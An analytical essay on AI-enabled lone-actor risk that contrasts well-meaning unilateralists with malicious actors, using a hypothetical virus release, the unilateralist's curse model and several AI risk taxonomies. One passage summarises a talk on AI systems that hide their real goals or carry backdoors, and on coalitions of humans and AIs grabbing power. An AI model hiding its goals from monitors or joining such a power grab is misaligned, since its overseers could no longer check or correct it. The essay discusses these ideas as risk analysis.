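# Well-meaning unilateralists and malicious actors in the analysis of AI-enabled lone-actor risk

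## Two kinds of lone actor: those who err and those who intend harm

AI-enabled lone-actor risk is the risk that one person, or a very small group, will use AI to do something that harms a great many people. Some of these people would intend the harm, while others would cause it by misjudging an act they meant to be helpful. The unilateralist's curse, a formal result from 2016, explains why well-meaning mistakes happen too often when many people can each act alone, but it does not cover people who intend harm.

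Two hypothetical cases show the difference. In the first, a virologist working alone uses an AI system to design a weakened virus meant to spread from person to person and make them immune to a deadly disease. Her own tests look good, and she expects that regulators would take years to approve it and that people would die in the meantime, so she releases it. The virus turns dangerous as it spreads and kills two million people. In the second, a man gets hold of the same virus and releases it because he wants people to die and has worked out that it will turn dangerous. It also kills two million people.

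Someone who studied only the outbreaks could not tell these cases apart. They would also need to know what the virologist and the man wanted to achieve and what each expected to happen.

### Lone actors and uplift

A lone actor is a person, or a very small group, who can carry out an act without anyone else's consent or help. Whether someone is a lone actor depends partly on the act. A virologist is one when she releases a sample, but not when she seeks a licence for a medicine, because that requires other people's agreement. AI can widen the range of things one person can do alone. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out that automation makes a bad actor less dependent on other people. One person can use a car as a weapon today, and might use a fleet of cars in future. Automation also makes a well-meaning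 person less dependent on others, including colleagues who might have objected.

Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI system, compared with other available tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a study that measures it an uplift study. Researchers give some people an AI system and others only, say, internet access, then compare how well they do at the same task. If 10 in 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 25 in 100 with the AI system, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Studying a real weapons task could break national law or international treaties, so researchers often substitute a harmless one, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. The evidence up to the end of 2025 was mixed. Earlier studies had found little or no uplift, but a more recent one found that AI systems without safeguards helped substantially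 with such substitute tasks.

These studies measure ability but not motive. An AI system that makes it easier to design a virus helps both a well-meaning virologist and a man who intends harm.

### Four types of actor

Knowing what lone actors want and what they believe their acts will do is enough to sort them into types.

| Type | What the person wants | What the person believes the act will do |
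|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning unilateralist | The common good | Good on balance, on a private judgment that may be wrong |
| Malicious actor | Harm to others | Harm others |
| Reckless actor | A private gain, such as money or fame | Bring the gain, and perhaps harm others, which counts for little |
| Ideologically motivated actor | A higher good, in all sincerity | Something most people call a grave harm, which serves the higher good |

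Classifying lone actors requires asking both what they want to achieve and what they expect to happen. If they were sorted only by aims, the virologist would be grouped with someone who kills to bring about a better world, since both want to do good. Sorting only by expectations would group that killer with the malicious actor, since both expect deaths.

Some boundaries between the types are blurry. The virologist may also like the thought of a prize, but this alone doesn't make her a reckless actor. A reasonable test is whether she would still go ahead for the prize if she learned that the release would kill people. People have mixed motives and are not always honest with themselves about them, so the types probably describe single decisions better than whole characters. Well-meaning unilateralists also include people who act alone on sound judgment and do no damage.

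### Error and terror

An older, simpler version of this distinction, with only two categories, appears in *Our final hour* (2003) by the British astronomer Martin Rees. The book's subtitle lists "terror, error, and environmental disaster" as threats to humankind in this century, and one chapter is titled "Post-2000 threats: terror and error".

In a February 2016 essay, *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, the philosopher Phil Torres credited the distinction between error and intended harm to Rees and others, and argued that it "only makes sense in the context of an agent". Torres also complained that scholars of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term prospects) had catalogued dangerous technologies in detail but had hardly looked at the people who might use them.

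In *Agential Risks*, a longer paper that followed in August, Torres (2016) compares two worlds. World X has many technologies that could wipe out its inhabitants, but these inhabitants are peaceable and almost never resort to violence. World Y has only one such technology, and its inhabitants are warlike. X looks far more dangerous if we count only the technologies, but Y looks more dangerous once we consider the inhabitants. Torres adds that a catastrophe would most likely come from error in X and from terror in Y. On this account, the distinction concerns only the intentions behind a catastrophe, so an error can be as destructive as an attack.

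Torres separates error from terror by whether the agent intended the catastrophe, which puts the line in a slightly different place than the four types would. An environmental extremist who would exterminate humanity for the sake of other species counts as terror, as does a man with a grudge against the world. The well-meaning and the reckless both count as error. Malicious people can also commit errors. Torres gives the examples of a doomsday cult that lets a pathogen escape while still preparing its attack, and a state seeking regional or global power that misjudges how many nuclear missiles it can safely fire and causes a nuclear winter.

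The same act can therefore be terror with respect to one outcome and error with respect to another. Someone who sets out to kill a thousand people but kills two million intended the smaller disaster and caused the larger one by mistake. Classifying actors by their aims mostly resolves the ambiguity, since this person is malicious even though they misjudged how many people would die.

### Where AI risk analyses put the well-meaning user

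Most analyses of AI risk also sort at least partly by intent, but they differ on whose intent counts. Asking where each would put the virologist is one way to compare them.

The scheme closest to Torres's is in Critch and Tsimerman's *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It classifies events in which all or almost all humans die, first by whether an intent to kill lay behind them, and then by whether that intent was a state's, an institution's, an individual's or an AI's. If the virologist's virus had killed nearly everyone, it would count as unintentional omnicide. Critch and Tsimerman illustrate that category with an economy run by robots that gradually stops growing food for people, a scenario in which nobody makes a decision that better advice could have changed. They also differ from Torres in how they treat a killer who causes more deaths than intended.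 They borrow the doctrine of transferred intent from homicide law, so someone who means to kill some people and ends up killing almost everyone has committed intentional omnicide.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) puts both kinds of actor under malicious use. It divides the risks into malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs, and describes the causes in the first category as intentional. Yet its chapter on malicious use includes a research team that publishes an AI system with biological skills for anyone to download, hoping to speed up research and save lives. Somebody else could then use the system to make bioweapons. A single group that thinks the benefits outweigh the risks can decide for everyone, even if no other group agrees. The paper calls this "recklessness", but by the definitions above the team is well-meaning, because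 it is not trading other people's safety for a private gain.

Putting the team in that chapter makes some sense, because the deaths in the story require a bioterrorist at the end of the chain. The virologist's case involves no bioterrorist, and her own act causes the deaths. The category for accidents doesn't obviously suit her either, since it deals with the organizations that develop and deploy AI. The malicious-use chapter also discusses people who might set AI systems loose because they believe in accelerating technology or have come to think that AIs deserve rights, and it calls those who reach the second view through attachment to chatbots "well-intentioned". So "malicious use" covers at least three of the four types. This does little harm as long as the remedy is to restrict access to dangerous systems, one of Hendrycks and colleagues' main recommendations. It would do more harm if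 someone used the category to decide whom to persuade.

Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, partly by asking which actor, if any, has bad intent. Misuse requires a user who intends harm, which rules the virologist out. In a mistake, the AI system produces something harmful without knowing that it will do harm, and the user neither asked for the harm nor intended it. Her disaster therefore counts as a mistake if the system was as unaware of the danger as she was. If the system had what it needed to foresee the deaths and helped her anyway, the case looks more like misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Either way, her own belief has almost no effect on the classification, which depends on what the system knew.

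One of their examples comes very close to the well-meaning unilateralist, though. They suggest that an AI system doing research might have developed "mirror life" (organisms made of mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules) without understanding the danger, if scientists had not already warned of it. A human researcher who did the same would clearly be a well-meaning unilateralist.

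Shah and colleagues then leave mistakes out of the scope of their paper because they consider them much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. They argue in part that where misuse is plausible, society already needs defences that can withstand an adversary, and that such defences should also withstand someone who is merely mistaken. This seems right for a defence like a locked door, but it is less convincing for defences that depend on distinguishing malicious people from well-meaning ones. One measure in the paper restricts dangerous capabilities to vetted users, and a qualified virologist with a clean record and a sincere wish to cure people would very likely pass the vetting.

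In an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The virologist fits none of these categories unless the system gave her false information or unfounded reassurance, in which case her disaster would start with a reliability failure. Her use was not malicious, because she did not intend harm. A malfunction is a failure of the system to operate as its developer or user intended, and her AI system may have done exactly what she asked. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy, not from one person's release of one virus. Bengio and colleagues say that their categories are not exhaustive, and a survey of AI systems understandably has no category for bad human judgment, but a government that used the three as a checklist would overlook her.

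### Ngo's argument for dropping a neighbouring line

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research done at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposes dropping one of the distinctions in these schemes, the one between misuse, where humans use AIs to do bad things, and misalignment, where AIs decide to do bad things themselves. Ngo argues that as AI systems turn from tools into agents, misusing one will increasingly mean telling it to do something on its own. The resulting events will look much the same whether a human or the AI had the idea, "except for the very first bit".

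Ngo supports this on both technical and governance grounds. Much of the same technical work helps against both threats. Monitoring users needs much of the same machinery as monitoring AIs, and detecting an AI that hides its real goals resembles detecting one with a backdoor, since in both cases some rare input makes its behaviour change radically. For governance, Ngo thinks it matters more which actors are involved. Openly published AI looks dangerous if the worry is terrorists with bioweapons, but it may look desirable if the worry is states with bioweapons, because those states will have AI regardless and open publication helps the defenders. Ngo suggests replacing the old pair with "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, and holds that we usually need not know who is in charge inside them.

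There is still a good reason to keep the distinction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI, or getting it to act in accordance with human goals, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI system that faithfully pursues its user's goals is less likely to go wrong on its own but more useful to a user who wants to kill. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. But if a measure can lower one risk while raising the other, treating the two as a single risk makes the trade-off hard to see.

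Ngo's argument applies only in part to these two kinds of human user, whom it was not about. It holds for whatever happens after the release, because the same vaccines and masks help whether the virologist or the man caused the outbreak. It may also hold for a company that screens requests to its AI system, because the man can describe himself as a researcher with a vaccine, and the company cannot see his motives.

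The argument does not hold for the period before the release. The technical overlap Ngo describes exists largely because both threats involve an adversary, often one that conceals what it is doing. The virologist has no reason to hide her thinking from a colleague who might spot the flaw in it. Ngo is willing to neglect the "very first bit", but in her case that is the decision to go ahead, the one point at which an argument could have stopped her. She would not count as part of a misaligned coalition anyway, because she is not trying to grab power. If anything, Ngo's point about governance, that the right policy depends on who is acting, favours sorting human users more finely.

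### What a change of belief can do

Torres suggested in the February essay that each type of agent might need its own preventive measures. Suppose that on the evening before the release, the virologist and the man both receive and trust a forecast of two million deaths. The virologist cancels, because she wanted to save lives and now believes that the release would kill people. The man learns that his plan will work, which removes any doubts he had about the virus. A reckless actor might ignore the forecast unless it also included a prison sentence for the actor. An ideologically motivated actor may have already counted the deaths and think them justified, in which case the disagreement is about values and a better forecast would not resolve it.

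Better evidence and second opinions change what a person believes an act will do. Whether the new belief stops the person depends on what they want, and these remedies assume that they want to avoid the harm.

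## How well-meaning people cause harm by misjudging, and what corrects it

Suppose the virologist is one of five who each have the weakened virus and could release it. They work separately, they all want to save lives, and each gets questions like this right far more often than wrong. Four study their data and decide the virus is too dangerous. The fifth decides it is safe enough and releases it, and two million people die.

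The fifth virologist's judgment may be as good as anyone's. When five people estimate the same thing separately, one of them has to be the most optimistic, and a release takes only one person. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) built a small mathematical model of this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* and showed how quickly the danger grows with the number of people who could act.

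### The model

N people can each carry out an act alone. The act's true value, V*, is its contribution to the common good, which is negative if the act does net harm. Nobody knows V*, but each person has an estimate of it, V* + d, where d is their random error. The errors are independent and follow a distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x. Each person acts if their estimate is above zero.

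Now suppose that V* is negative, so that nobody should act.

1. A person acts by mistake if V* + d is above zero, which happens when d is larger than −V*. The probability of this is p = 1 − F(−V*).
2. The same person rightly holds back with probability F(−V*).
3. All N people hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, because their errors are independent.
4. The act goes ahead unless all N hold back, so its probability is P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

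Bostrom and colleagues' examples use normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so a V* of −1 is a harm about as large as a typical error. F(1) is 0.841, so one person alone would go ahead with the act about 16% of the time. With four people, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.841^4, or 49.9%. (Bostrom and colleagues say it passes 50% at four, which is very slightly off.) With five people, it is 58%.

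The table gives the probability that somebody goes ahead, for three levels of harm.

| People who could act | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | over 99% | 97% | 37% |

Very harmful acts are less likely, because few people make a mistake big enough to overlook the harm. But this protection weakens as the number of people grows, and with 100 people even an act with a V* of −2 goes ahead about 90% of the time. An earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), proved that the probability P that the act goes ahead approaches 1 as the number of people N increases, unless mistakes have a maximum size and the act is too harmful for even the largest mistake to hide.

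Wrongly holding back does much less damage than wrongly acting. If V* is +1, each of five people has a 16% chance of wrongly holding back, but the good act fails to happen only if all five do, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000. One person's excessive caution rarely matters because somebody else will act. But one overly optimistic person is enough to cause harm, and the others can't prevent it by holding back.

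Economists call a very similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. Several firms bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, and each bids what it thinks the field is worth. The firm with the highest estimate wins, but it has probably overestimated the value, so it pays too much. Even if the average of the firms' estimates is excellent, it doesn't set the price, just as the average of the virologists' estimates doesn't affect whether somebody releases the virus. With errors of the kind in the model, the most optimistic of five people overestimates by 1.16 on average, and the most optimistic of 100 by 2.5. The main difference is that each bidder wants a good deal for itself, while each person in the model wants what is good for everyone.

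### What the result depends on

Bostrom and colleagues first emphasise that in the cases of the unilateralist's curse they describe, "the risk of erroneously undertaking an initiative is not caused by self-interest". Selfish people can also do harm by acting alone, either because what is good for them is bad for everyone else or because they overestimate even their own gain, as a footnote in the 2013 working paper points out. Better estimates would help with the second problem but not with the first, which is the usual problem with a reckless actor.

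Real cases rarely fit the model exactly. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, which is the kind of misjudgment the model describes, but he also wanted them for hunting.

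The result requires more than a shared wish for the common good, because people can disagree about what the common good is. The working paper assumes that everybody shares "a single utility function", so they would all rank the possible outcomes the same way if they knew what those outcomes were. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2012), a technical note written to accompany the paper, makes the same assumption. Under this assumption, people disagree only about the facts. If four virologists with the same values and equally good data refuse to release the virus, the fifth has strong evidence that she has missed something. If they refuse because their values differ from hers, as they will if she has unusual moral views, she learns much less about the virus.

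The model also assumes that errors are unbiased, with people as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, so the curse can arise without any general lean towards optimism. If people do lean that way, the risk is higher still, though Bostrom and colleagues treat that as a separate problem. A general lean towards pessimism could partly cancel the curse, but they think this is probably rare. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, suggests a reason to expect optimism, since people tend to overrate their own ideas. It adds that careless people are more likely to act wrongly and also likely to carry out the act badly. The simple model leaves this out because it gives the act the same value whoever does it.

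The effect of adding more virologists also depends on how independent their errors are. If all five made exactly the same error, they would all be right or all be wrong together, and the probability of a release would stay at 16% however many of them there were. A vote among them would also go wrong 16% of the time, because each extra voter would repeat the same mistake. Something like this could happen if they all took their estimates from the same AI system. In practice, errors are probably partly shared, because people read the same papers but run different tests, so extra people add some risk and also some information.

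Finally, everyone in the model acts on their own estimate without taking the other people into account. This is the assumption a well-meaning person can most easily change, and Bostrom and colleagues propose that they should. Under their principle of conformity, people "acting out of concern for the common good" who could each do something alone should do it less often, by enough to cancel the curse. They can comply in three broad ways.

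### Talking before acting

The virologist could start by showing her data to the other four. One of them may have run a test she didn't think of, or may spot a flaw in hers. If the five pooled their estimates and acted on the average, their errors would largely cancel out. For an act with a V* of −1, the probability of going ahead would fall from 58% to about 1%.

To do this, she has to find the others, show them her work, and be willing to change her mind. She also has to wait while they look at it, which is hard for someone who thinks people are dying in the meantime.

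Sometimes people can't consult one another before acting. Those who could carry out the same act may not know of one another, and if the act is releasing dangerous information, consulting widely may itself release it. Full discussion also doesn't guarantee agreement. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same prior beliefs, know each other's conclusions, and know that they know them. But Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this tells us much about ordinary disputes, mainly because people don't start from the same beliefs.

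People can do some checking of their plans even without a full discussion. The essay on digital minds suggests asking why nobody has already acted on the idea if it is so good. In its invented example, ten groups each have a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful campaign, so the chance that all ten avoid it is only about 35%. If looking hard for flaws in their own plans and asking others to do the same cuts each group's error rate to 3%, that chance rises to about 74%. Even then, a harmful campaign would go ahead about a quarter of the time, and more often if there were more groups.

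### Correcting one's own estimate

Experienced bidders for an oil field can counter the winner's curse without talking to anybody. They work out what the field is worth if their own estimate turns out to be the highest, and bid no more than that, which economists call bid shading. A well-meaning unilateralist can make a similar adjustment, called estimate correction, by lowering her estimate of the act's value to allow for the chance that she is the most optimistic of many judges.

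The reasoning goes like this. If someone else is going to release the virus anyway, her decision makes no difference. It matters only if everyone else holds back, so she should work out what the virus is worth in that case. Bostrom and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule, where "win" means being the person whose decision settles the matter:

P(V* | win) = P(win | V*) × P(V*) / P(win)

She should then act only if the average of V* under this new distribution is above zero.

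A simpler version is to choose a threshold T and act only on estimates above it. If everyone uses the same threshold, the best T maximises the average of V* × [1 − F(T − V*)^N] over the possible values of V*. It therefore depends on what kinds of acts people tend to face. Bostrom and colleagues assume that V*, like the errors, is normally distributed around zero with a variance of 1. The best threshold is then zero when only one person can act, 0.54 when two can, and 1 when four can.

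So a virologist with an estimate of 0.8 should release the virus if only she can, but not if three others could too, even though the virus and her data are the same in both cases. With four people and a V* of −1, a threshold of 1 lowers the probability of a release from 50% to about 9%. The threshold also prevents some good releases. If V* is +1, someone releases the virus about 94% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% without the correction.

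In his technical note, Armstrong shows that this kind of restraint is stable. If people have the same preferences, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and cannot communicate, then no one can improve on their best shared strategy by departing from it alone. A well-meaning person who understood this would therefore have no reason to abandon it.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that the curse as usually described applies only to people who reason badly. It assumes that each person receives a "good" or "bad" signal, which is right with some fixed probability, and that good and bad acts are equally common. Suppose five people follow signals that are right 75% of the time, and one of them gets a "good" signal. Her decision matters only if the other four all got "bad", and in that case the probability that the act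 is good is 1 in 28, so she should hold back.

But the others can reason the same way, and if everybody always holds back, she learns nothing from their inaction and should trust her signal after all. They can avoid this loop if each person acts on a "good" signal only some of the time. With 15 people, the right proportion is about 15%.

This helps less than one might hope. By the post's formulas, 15 people who follow their signals will carry out a bad act 99% of the time, while 15 who reason perfectly will still do so about 43% of the time and will miss a good act about 18% of the time. A majority vote gets either kind of case wrong less than 2% of the time. The results look worse than those for the threshold partly because a "good" signal doesn't show how good the act looks, so people can't act only in the clearest cases. Even so, the post's results support voting fairly strongly, despite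 its title.

Estimate correction also requires knowledge that people seldom have. They need to notice that others could do the same thing, guess how many could, and know roughly how large everyone's errors tend to be. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this correction is often infeasible for people. The post offers a more hopeful view, citing research on federal auctions in which firms allowed for the winner's curse impressively well.

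*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence from eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played economic games. As in the model, everyone who could act had the same goal but different information. People often went ahead when the act looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more, and on the whole they acted too often. They were also reluctant to be solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from doing things that looked worthwhile. This reluctance reduced the excess action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

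Fear of blame can thus have some of the same effect as correcting one's estimate, without any calculation. Unfortunately, it seems to help most when few people can act, while the curse is worst when many can. Firms that bid in auctions may do better because they bid repeatedly and lose money when they get it wrong, whereas the virologist will probably face her decision only once.

### Deferring in action but not in belief

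A deference norm requires a person to leave the decision to a group, an institution or a vote, whatever that person believes. The virologist may still think the virus is safe and may say so to anyone, as long as she doesn't release it. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought".

In their simplest example, which is deliberately silly, everyone leaves the decision to the tallest person who could carry out the act, and that person follows his or her own estimate. This removes the curse because height has nothing to do with optimism, so the risk falls back to that of a single person. However, the tallest person may be biased, and hardly anybody would accept the rule.

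They take three other norms more seriously:

- Follow existing laws and customs, if everyone's doing so would lift the curse. The virologist would apply to the regulators and wait.
- Promote a majority vote among the people who could act, and abide by the result. A vote in effect follows the median estimate, so one very optimistic person cannot decide it.
- Imagine such a vote, and act only if you think the majority would be in favour. This works without any communication, but it demands an honest guess about what other people think. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, though the norm still helps if the optimists realise that they are optimists.

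The next table compares several rules for five people, using the same kind of errors as before. The best threshold is 1 for four people and slightly higher for five.

| Rule | Harmful act (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good act (V* = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
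| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Everyone pools estimates and acts on the average | 1% | 99% |
| Any one person can veto | under 0.1% | 42% |

The last row shows that giving everyone a veto would be a mistake, because the most pessimistic person then decides and good acts fail more than half the time. Bostrom and colleagues consider this the same curse in reverse, and suggest that some UN Security Council vetoes may be examples.

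Voting works very well here, but it depends on people thinking for themselves. If the virologists adjusted their opinions to match the group before voting, their errors would no longer be independent and the vote would lose much of its value. This is a practical reason for people not to defer to the group in what they believe, in addition to the difficulty of believing things on command.

Deciding who should vote is harder. Suppose three people could carry out an act that would affect millions, and two of them favour it while almost everyone else opposes it. A vote among the three seems a poor way to decide. It may also be skewed, because people who thought the act was a bad idea may never have learned how to do it. In another case, one of five countries plans to go ahead with a climate project whatever the result, and the other four might reasonably refuse to count its vote. Bostrom and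 colleagues leave these questions open.

National laws don't help much if countries disagree, because the country most in favor of an action will allow it. The unilateralist's curse then applies to countries instead of individuals. In such cases people may have to create a new procedure. In 1974, for example, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines that most of the field accepted.

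All of these norms require people to refrain from doing something they still believe would do good. The virologist might ask why she should obey a rule when she thinks it is wrong in this case and people are dying as a result. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues draw a parallel with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is normally justified if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by relying on their own judgment. The virologist already wants to save lives, and the argument for deference is that people in her position will save more lives over many such decisions if they all follow the rule. She can accept this argument and still think the rule is wrong about her virus.

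### The objection from history

Many people we now admire acted alone when almost everyone around them disagreed. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection to the principle of conformity, and admit that it is not at all clear whether the principle would have made history go better. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most others with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet. The working paper also discussed Galileo, who by the same reasoning should perhaps have obeyed the Church.

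Hornbein (2020) argues the point much more strongly in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post. He adds the examples of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm, along with Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. Hornbein thinks that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the drawbacks, and that a general principle of conformity would just slow progress. Where special caution is needed, as with weapons technology, he says people already understand the dangers and altruists acting alone are "at most a minor factor". He would rather hear arguments about specific harms.

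Some of these examples don't really count against the principle. Schindler and Tubman faced people who did not share their goals. A slaveholder's objection to Tubman's rescues was not evidence that she had misjudged their value, so under the model she had no reason to defer to it. A commenter on Hornbein's post makes a similar point about Galileo and Ellsberg. Semmelweis is a better example for Hornbein, since the doctors who rejected his advice presumably also wanted their patients to live.

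Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes of people who acted alone better than the failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more spectacular. They add that a vote that included the public might have gone in Ellsberg's favour. The working paper also suggests that humanity may in effect have made one large bet on science and innovation and been lucky that it succeeded.

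The working paper's most important reply is that other forces have held people back. If scholars in past centuries were far too deferential, the curse may have done some good by pushing them the other way. It would then be wrong to remove the curse and leave the excessive deference in place, which the paper compares to putting a new boot on one foot and keeping an old moccasin on the other. This is a significant concession, because it means that whether to follow the principle depends on how strong the other restraints are in a particular field.

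Bostrom and colleagues think these restraints are now weak in science, which rewards originality. Hornbein thinks they are as strong as ever, and lists the urge to conform, loyalty to one's group and the punishment of dissenters. The experiments by Lewis and colleagues give some support to the first view, since participants usually acted too often despite fearing blame. But the participants didn't risk prison or their careers, so the experiments probably understate how strong these restraints are in real life.

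Hornbein says that the most important restraint is the difficulty of working out better ways of doing things. In the virologist's case, AI would weaken this restraint more directly than any other, because a capable system could do much of that work for her.

### Where institutions already deal with the problem

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. Many cities could probably afford to cool the planet by putting sulphates into the stratosphere, and if each decided for itself, one of them almost certainly would. Yet a city seems very unlikely to do this over the objections of the rest of the world. Countries have learned to handle such matters through long and tedious negotiations, in which they also share their information and estimates.

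In other fields, society benefits from people who are too optimistic. Most new businesses are probably a bad idea, but a market economy needs people to keep starting them. Armstrong also describes a researcher who uses a computer to search for malaria drugs and finds a promising molecule that may have side effects. Drug development has many later stages for finding out whether the molecule is dangerous, so Armstrong says the researcher should almost certainly pass it on, even though many competitors are doing similar searches and the curse might seem to call for caution.

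On this view, the curse matters most where no such protection exists. Armstrong names three kinds of case. The first is a small chance of an extreme disaster, which society tends to prepare for badly because such disasters are rare. Researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them defended their work by pointing to the usual internal reviews, which were not designed for a risk of that size. The second is a weakly regulated field, such as leaded petrol in the 1920s. The third is new technology, which governments seldom regulate well in advance. Armstrong thought in 2016 that future AI would belong to all three, though the AI of the time did not.

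This is a useful correction to the model, which contains no regulators or later tests, and it counts fairly clearly against the virologist. If the malaria researcher is wrong, other people can catch the mistake by testing the molecule before any patient takes it. The virologist could use a similar process but skips it because it is slow. Once her virus is spreading from person to person, nobody can run the tests that would have caught her mistake.

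## Why correction and deference fail on malicious actors

Further tests might have stopped the virologist, but they would not stop someone who releases the same virus to kill people.

### The model with the aim reversed

The model of the unilateralist's curse needs one change to describe the malicious man. He acts if his estimate of the act's value, V* + d, is below zero, rather than above zero as the virologist does, because a negative value means net harm, which he wants. His probability of acting is therefore F(−V*), which was the virologist's probability of holding back. The table uses the same errors as before, with a standard deviation of 1.

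| True value of the act | A well-meaning person acts | A malicious person acts |
|---|---|---|
| V* = +1 | 84% | 16% |
| V* = −0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| V* = −1 | 16% | 84% |
| V* = −3 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A terrible act usually looks terrible, which helps keep well-meaning people from committing it by mistake. It also means that the worst acts are the ones malicious people are least likely to overlook.

At V* = −3, perfectly accurate information would lower the virologist's chance of acting from 0.1% to zero and raise the man's from 99.9% to 100%. His chance would barely rise because he was almost sure to see the harm anyway. If his errors were three times as large, he would have a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the virus did more good than harm and dropping the plan, and accurate information would remove that chance.

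### The three remedies in his hands

Suppose the virologist responsibly shows her data to the four other people who have the virus, and the man is one of them. The other three may well talk her out of the release, but he learns that the virus turns dangerous as it spreads, which he may not have known.

A malicious actor can also lie. If the five actors average their estimates, he can push the average above zero by reporting a large enough number. A majority vote is less vulnerable. With four honest voters and one who always votes in favour, an act at V* = −1 passes about 12% of the time, compared with 3% when all five are honest.

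Even asking people to be careful can reveal dangerous information. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a history in which nuclear bombs are easy to make from common materials, and the physicist Leo Szilard is the first to realise it. Szilard could ask his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, but few would listen, and explaining his reasons would let more people know the secret.

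Estimate correction also helps a malicious actor more than it hinders him, because malicious actors have a unilateralist's curse of their own. If five of them consider an act that would do good (V* = +1), there is a 58% chance that at least one misjudges it as harmful and carries it out. If they all correct for this by acting only on estimates below −1, that chance falls to 11%, but each of them is still about 98% likely to carry out a harmful act with V* = −3.

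The correction would also improve a malicious actor's choice of target. If he picks the most harmful-looking of many plans, it will tend to do less harm than he expected, just as the winning bidder for an oil field tends to overpay. If he allows for this, he will discount the plans he knows least about and choose one that is more likely to do what he expects.

A vote doesn't stop a malicious actor because he never meant to obey it. The argument for deference is that it saves more lives in the long run, which gives him no reason to comply. The closest case is a country that would ignore a vote on a climate project. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that leaving such a country out of the vote might encourage it to accept the result. That could work on a government that wants a say, but a malicious actor loses nothing he cares about if nobody counts his vote.

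Deference can even make things worse when everyone in a group has bad aims. The 2013 working paper by Bostrom and colleagues describes a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom can wreck it by withdrawing. Society is probably better off if each boss leaves when he wants to, whatever the others think. A footnote adds that if the bosses believed they were serving the common good, they would try to follow the principle of conformity and so help keep the cartel together.

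### Reckless actors, who are only partly mistaken

The working paper's footnote on self-interest distinguishes between actors whose interests really conflict with the common good and actors who overestimate their own gain. Better information can have opposite effects in these two cases.

Suppose someone would release the virus to sell a treatment for it, ignoring the deaths. V* is −3 whether the scheme would make or lose money. If the scheme's true value to this person is +1, an estimate with the usual errors leads to a release 84% of the time, and accurate information makes it certain. If the true value is −1 because the scheme would lose money, the estimate leads to a release 16% of the time, and accurate information prevents it.

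All three kinds of actor follow the same rule. A person acts if g + w × (estimated V*) is above zero, where g is the private gain and w is the weight the person gives to the common good. A well-meaning unilateralist has a g of zero and a w of 1. A malicious actor has a negative w. A reckless actor has a small positive w, so a modest gain can outweigh a disaster. For example, if g is 0.5 and a reckless actor correctly estimates V* at −3, they act if w is below one sixth. Fines and prison sentences lower g, so they can stop a reckless actor who already knows that people will die but gives those deaths little weight.

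### The apocalyptic residual

Some people might act in ways that destroy civilization even if they would suffer severely for it. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual", a term he uses in discussing the vulnerable world hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways first. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

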